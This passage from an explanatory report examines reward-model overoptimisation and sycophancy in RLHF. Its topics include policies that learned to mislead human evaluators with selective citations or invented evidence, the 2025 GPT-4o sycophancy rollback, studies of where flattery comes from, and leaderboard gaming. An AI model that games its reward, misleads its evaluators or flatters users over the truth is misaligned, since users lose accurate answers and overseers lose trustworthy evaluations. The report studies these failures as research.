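| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

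Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so approval rose mostly because evaluators accepted more wrong answers. When the policy was trained against the reward model built from Arena votes, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The policies had learned, for example, to support a wrong answer by citing the passage selectively or inventing evidence.

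These figures may be unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims, though they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The programming task also used no reward model, so it is only indirect evidence about the optimisation claim. The evaluators worked under time pressure, and their error rates on two-way questions were above 40% even before training. We can't take the table as an estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but it does show that a test with human judges should measure more than approval, because all three policies would have looked better after training if Wen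 and colleagues had measured only that.

### Why a small average error is not enough

A reward model with low error on ordinary responses can still produce a bad policy, because training can make rare responses common. Suppose the reward model overrates a response by 50 points, and that response has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. The mistake adds only 0.00005 points to the average error, and a test set of a few thousand responses will almost certainly not include it. If training makes the policy write this response most of the time, nearly all of the policy's reward is error.

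For best-of-n, we can calculate how far a low average error limits the error among winning responses. Let ε be the average size of the error over the original model's responses. A response can win only if it appears among the n samples, so its chance of winning is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw. The average error among winners is therefore at most nε. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.4 for best-of-4 but 100 for best-of-1,000, which is too large to be useful. The actual error may be much smaller, as in the normal example, but that depends on the shape of the error distribution, and a low average error alone does not ensure it.

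Aouad and colleagues describe a result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. The fitted reward converges to the true one with more data, but a policy trained on it can still fail. Training on a pessimistic estimate, which is lower where the comparisons leave the reward uncertain, succeeds as long as the comparisons cover the relevant kinds of response.

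Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a much more powerful optimiser that knows its environment and can choose any course of action. They prove that under certain conditions, maximising a fixed but imperfect objective leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A single preference label supplies at most one bit. Limiting the optimiser's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Their theorem concerns objectives that score outcomes in the world, so it doesn't apply directly to a chatbot scored one response at a time. As in the smaller experiments, though, an imperfect score that is useful under weak optimisation can become harmful when optimised strongly.

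### KL penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, policies trained with a KL penalty got higher scores from the smaller reward model than policies trained without one at the same KL divergence, but their gold scores were the same. The penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A stronger penalty can also prevent useful improvement. Raychev and colleagues varied the equivalent setting in DPO, and the peak gold rating rose from 357 with the strongest regularisation to 1122 with the weakest. These runs lasted about 260 steps, so the weakly regularised policies may simply have got further in the same time, and their ratings might have declined in a longer run.

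An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, on the theory that if one model overrates a response, the others may not. In the normal example, averaging four reward models with independent errors would raise the quality of the best of 100 responses from 1.8 to 2.2. If half of the error variance came from biases shared by all four models, quality would reach only about 2.0. Even an infinitely large ensemble would not do much better, because averaging can't remove a shared error. Models trained on the same labels share the annotators' mistakes. Developers can also use the lowest score in the ensemble instead of the average, so that a large overestimate by one model can't make a response win.

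Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but do not eliminate it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) object that ensembles require training and running several large models. They propose a single reward model that represents its own uncertainty and relies on a few features, and they report that it substantially reduces overoptimisation.

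Fresh labels address the extrapolation problem more directly. The developer trains the policy for a while, has annotators compare its new responses, retrains the reward model and repeats the cycle. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, dividing a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold gain by

β · d · log k.

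With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.8. Covering the same distance in four rounds would give a gain of about 4.3. This calculated figure is probably optimistic, because the coefficients may get worse as easy improvements run out. The formula must also fail for very short rounds, since otherwise more and more frequent relabelling would bring unlimited gains.

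Relabelling doesn't correct the errors that α already reflects, such as random noise in the scores, or faults that annotators don't notice. If the policy has learned to support wrong answers with invented evidence and annotators approve of them, each new round of labels teaches the reward model to score such answers higher. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

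### Where the score stays usable

The score is most dependable for responses that resemble the labelled ones, which in practice come from best-of-n with a small n or from a short period of training. Nobody has found a KL divergence that is safe for every reward model. In the experiments with gold models, the useful range of KL divergence grew with the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data, and a reward model trained on too few comparisons had hardly any useful range.

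A limit on optimisation that works for one policy may not work for another. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues counted training steps instead, and found that larger policies peaked sooner when the judge was a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. The policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130, the one with 4 billion at about step 320, and the two smallest at around step 460, near the end of training. A developer who used a small policy's schedule to train a large one would have trained it well past its peak.

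Developers therefore need to find the peak for each run by judging samples at intervals with something other than the reward model they are optimising. They can use an answer key for mathematics, but for helpfulness or concision they need people with enough time to check the facts and notice what is missing. People in a hurry may approve of more samples as the score rises, even if the samples are no better.

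Even within one run, the useful range differs between prompts. A policy that has learned to answer the boiling-point question with "100 °C (212 °F)" can't improve that answer further, but its travel itineraries may still be getting better. An average over all prompts can keep rising because the itineraries are improving, even while the boiling-point answer becomes padded again.

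## Evidence from deployed assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts of the episode.

### The GPT-4o update

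OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists what these signals are meant to measure, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update included fresher training data, changes to memory and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These button ratings differ from preference-pair labels because the user rates a single reply and is also the person who asked the question.

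Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An invented example shows how this can happen even if neither signal gets worse. Suppose a candid reply scores 2.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 1.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the candid reply wins 2.1 to 1.8. At a weight of 1.5, the flattering reply wins 2.6 to 2.3. Adding signals therefore relies on the distance claim, because someone has to decide how much user approval makes up for a lower primary score.

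Before launch, the results of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results from users, and it launched the update.

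The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had praised almost any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI says that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

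The prediction claim seems to have held, in that a model trained partly on users' approval did win approval from users in the trial. The ranking claim failed for at least some replies, since OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour the more agreeable one. The optimisation claim failed most clearly, because training made well-liked behaviour more common until the replies were worse by OpenAI's own standard, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The user trial was poorly suited to catching this because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which largely overlapped with the new reward signal. Users may approve of praise for a business plan long before they find out whether the plan works.

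The episode shows that such a failure can reach a very large product despite good test results. We don't know how often the model flattered people, because OpenAI published no rate and complaints come only from users who noticed and objected. We also can't isolate the cause, because several things changed at once. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later blamed the combination of changes and said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. It did not publish a comparison that removed only the thumbs signal, so we don't know whether the update would have been acceptable without that signal.

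### Whether people choose agreement over truth

Well before this update, researchers suspected that human approval caused sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2. But all five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so these tests couldn't show whether feedback was responsible.

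The researchers therefore examined 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the reply matched the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices. If the other features were the same, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, though people also favoured truthful replies.

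When Sharma and colleagues then optimised replies against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Best-of-n sampling with this reward model gave less truthful replies than best-of-n sampling with the same reward model when its prompt included an explicit user request for the truth. Both people and reward models tended to prefer corrections to convincingly written replies that confirmed a user's mistake, but not reliably.

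But a reply can also match a user's views because the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) try to separate this case from flattery. They had a language model judge whether each user claim was valid, then grade each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, the model agreed with the majority of human labels on 92%.

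They applied it to three sets of human choices: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset that covers annotators in five countries and was designed to study diverse values. The table shows how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
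|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits Community Alignment well and HH-RLHF reasonably well, but Chatbot Arena is an exception. Its voters' preference for validation on invalid moral claims is the largest in the paper's breakdown by type of claim. That estimate may be imprecise, since the researchers included any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only about 100 the margin of error would be roughly 14 points. Arena voters also seem to prefer validation more when the stakes are higher, by 7.8 points on low-stakes claims and 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while in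 HH-RLHF the preference falls from 12.5 points to 2.9.

The differences between datasets suggest that there is no single human preference for flattery that a reward model could learn. The preference seems to depend on who the annotators are, what they discuss and what instructions they receive.

### How training can amplify a small preference

A weak tendency in the labels can have a large effect on the policy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They take a prompt that expresses a false belief and divide the possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct them.

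The process begins with annotators choosing between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Each pair of replies has some log-odds that an annotator picks the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices, the reward model will give agreeing replies the higher average score exactly when the average of these log-odds across pairs is positive. If Bradley–Terry fits only roughly, the average must be large enough to outweigh the error. The average can be negative even when a majority prefers the agreeing reply on most pairs, because a few pairs on which almost everyone rejects it can outweigh the rest.

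Training then raises the probability of high-scoring replies. Under the formula for the ideal aligned model, where β is the weight on the KL penalty, the odds of an agreeing reply change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (average exp(r/β) over agreeing replies) / (average exp(r/β) over correcting replies).

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer agreement, all agreeing replies get one score, and all correcting replies get another. The agreeing score is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the original model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, training with β = 1 raises this to 27%. Training with β = 0.1 raises it to 94%, even though only 60% of annotators preferred agreement. With the same moderate training, a model that almost never agreed at first would change much less, because it would have few agreeing replies to make more common.

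Whether sycophancy rises or falls can also depend on the strength of optimisation. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, perhaps an especially warm and eloquent one, scores 5. Correcting replies have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. With a weak push towards high scores (β = 10), agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.4%. With a stronger push (β = 1), it rises to 59% because the rare agreeing replies that score 5 become much more likely. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly trained policy, would expect sycophancy to fall.

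Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. They generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n increased, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but this test supports its central prediction under ordinary conditions. Because correcting replies had the higher average score on most prompts, training on a typical mixture of prompts needn't increase sycophancy overall.

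The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the 60/40 example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the gap exactly and keep agreement at 20%. The researchers did not test this correction, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training. The policy may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who writes the prompt rates the replies. Someone with a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that confirms it because they think the reply is correct, whereas an independent annotator may not share the mistake. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and votes on Chatbot Arena both come from the person who wrote the prompt, so the conjecture would apply to both.

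Reward signals can favour agreement even without human raters. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a language model as the judge. The judge graded replies for values such as supportiveness or empathy, using rubrics that another model had written without any mention of sycophancy. Some rubrics still rewarded agreement. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that validate the user's views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

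For each of 20 values, the researchers compared training on a rubric that emphasised the value with training on one that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.3 percentage points more common with the rubrics that emphasised the values. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, and by then it was positive for all 20 values. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose these values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps were positive and others negative. Still, the experiment changed only the rubric, so it supports a causal conclusion that the GPT-4o episode cannot.

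### Sycophancy before preference training

If human approval were the main cause of sycophancy, it should rise sharply when developers begin to train on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Each model learned to predict text in pretraining, then to imitate example responses to instructions in supervised fine-tuning, and then went through preference training with DPO or a related method. Two of the models went through a further stage with checkable rewards.

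The researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and how often it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

| Test and model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
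| Abandons correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandons correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Sides with opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Sides with opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects self-image: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Protects self-image: OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
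| Protects self-image: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but most of the sycophancy was present before that training. The largest increase after fine-tuning came from OLMo 3's stage with checkable rewards, which raised its agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points, although that stage did not train on anyone's approval.

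It is less clear why fine-tuning has this effect. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, suggest that models become sycophantic as they learn to address a person instead of continuing a text. On open-ended questions, the pretrained version of Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 0.04 for emotionally validating the user, while the released assistant scored 0.58. In another experiment, they trained a model to talk to "John" instead of "user", and it was about as sycophantic towards people with other names. These comparisons combine fine-tuning and preference training, so they can't show which stage was responsible.

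Yang and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes sycophantic answers from others, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. They infer that most of the models' exposure to sycophancy came from fine-tuning.

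This part of the argument is weaker than the stage-by-stage scores. In two of the three models, the dataset with the highest activation consisted of maths problems about named characters, such as a Mr Johnson who takes his children to the pool. These problems don't look much like flattery, so the direction may partly reflect a friendly or personal style. Counting examples is also a poor guide to what preference training teaches, since DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. In all three models, the chosen responses activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones, which suggests the preference data pushed towards sycophancy, even if the effect was small.

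Earlier preference training may also have contributed, because much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that their developers had already trained on preferences. A small model fine-tuned to imitate a flattering assistant will look sycophantic, even though the flattery may have come from human approval during the larger model's training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In a preliminary check, they found that Stanford's SHP data activated the direction less than either kind of training data did. But SHP contains Reddit comments written by people, so this check can't show what assistants learned from their own preference training.

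### What would settle the dispute

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues describe what happens when a reward favours agreement, and find that it does so on a minority of prompts. Yang and colleagues measure the net change over a whole stage, where increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others. The label study explains why one dataset might lead to more sycophancy than another. None of these studies measured the reward signals OpenAI used, and models with three to eight billion parameters may respond differently from a large commercial assistant.

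A decisive experiment on the cause of sycophancy would start from a model fine-tuned only on text by people, or by models with no preference training. Researchers would train separate copies of it on choices by the people who wrote the prompts, by independent annotators and by a language model, using the same prompts and candidate replies. They would vary the strength of optimisation and track inappropriate agreement throughout. If sycophancy remained low after fine-tuning and rose only with the prompt-writers' choices, their approval would be the likely cause. If it was already high before preference training, better labels alone wouldn't fix it.

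Such an experiment would still not detect influences that begin after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models a paragraph describing the user just before a question designed to invite agreement. A profile that matched the user in the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't estimate how often real assistants flatter their users, but they show that an assistant can become more sycophantic without any change to its reward or weights. This makes OpenAI's remark about memory more plausible.

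### Public rankings built on votes

Approval also shapes products through public rankings. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn its users' votes into a rating for each chatbot. Developers advertise high rankings, so they have a reason to train chatbots to win votes even if they never use the votes as a reward.

In August 2024, the site's operators began to publish rankings adjusted for length and formatting. They added a term for style to the formula:

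P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ · d),

where s is a chatbot's rating, d is the difference in style between the two replies, and γ is the effect of style on votes, estimated from the same data. The operators measured style by length and by the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Suppose chatbot A wins 60% of its votes against B, a gap of 0.41, but its longer replies account for 0.50 of that. The adjusted gap is −0.09, so A would be expected to win only about 48% of votes if both wrote in the same style.

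The adjustment changed the order considerably. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a larger effect than formatting. This is good evidence that the original order partly reflected style. However, the adjustment also removes some of the credit for useful information in longer replies, so the adjusted order is not a pure ranking of substance.

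A dispute in April 2025 showed how developers could tune a model for the ranking. Meta publicised a high Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick, but it came from an experimental version optimised for conversation, not the model that Meta released. The released version ranked far lower when the operators added it. Later that month, Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. The operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis.

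Private testing matters because publishing only the best result is a form of best-of-n sampling. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would overstate the true one by about 20 points on average. When the variants differ, a developer who keeps the winner selects for whatever voters reward, including a style that has little to do with quality.

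An adjustment for length and formatting removes only the effects of features its designers thought to measure. If the margin in the label study is accurate, Arena voters also tended to prefer more validating replies when users made invalid moral claims. A chatbot could therefore gain votes by agreeing with mistaken users in short, plain paragraphs, and the adjustment would not reduce its rating.
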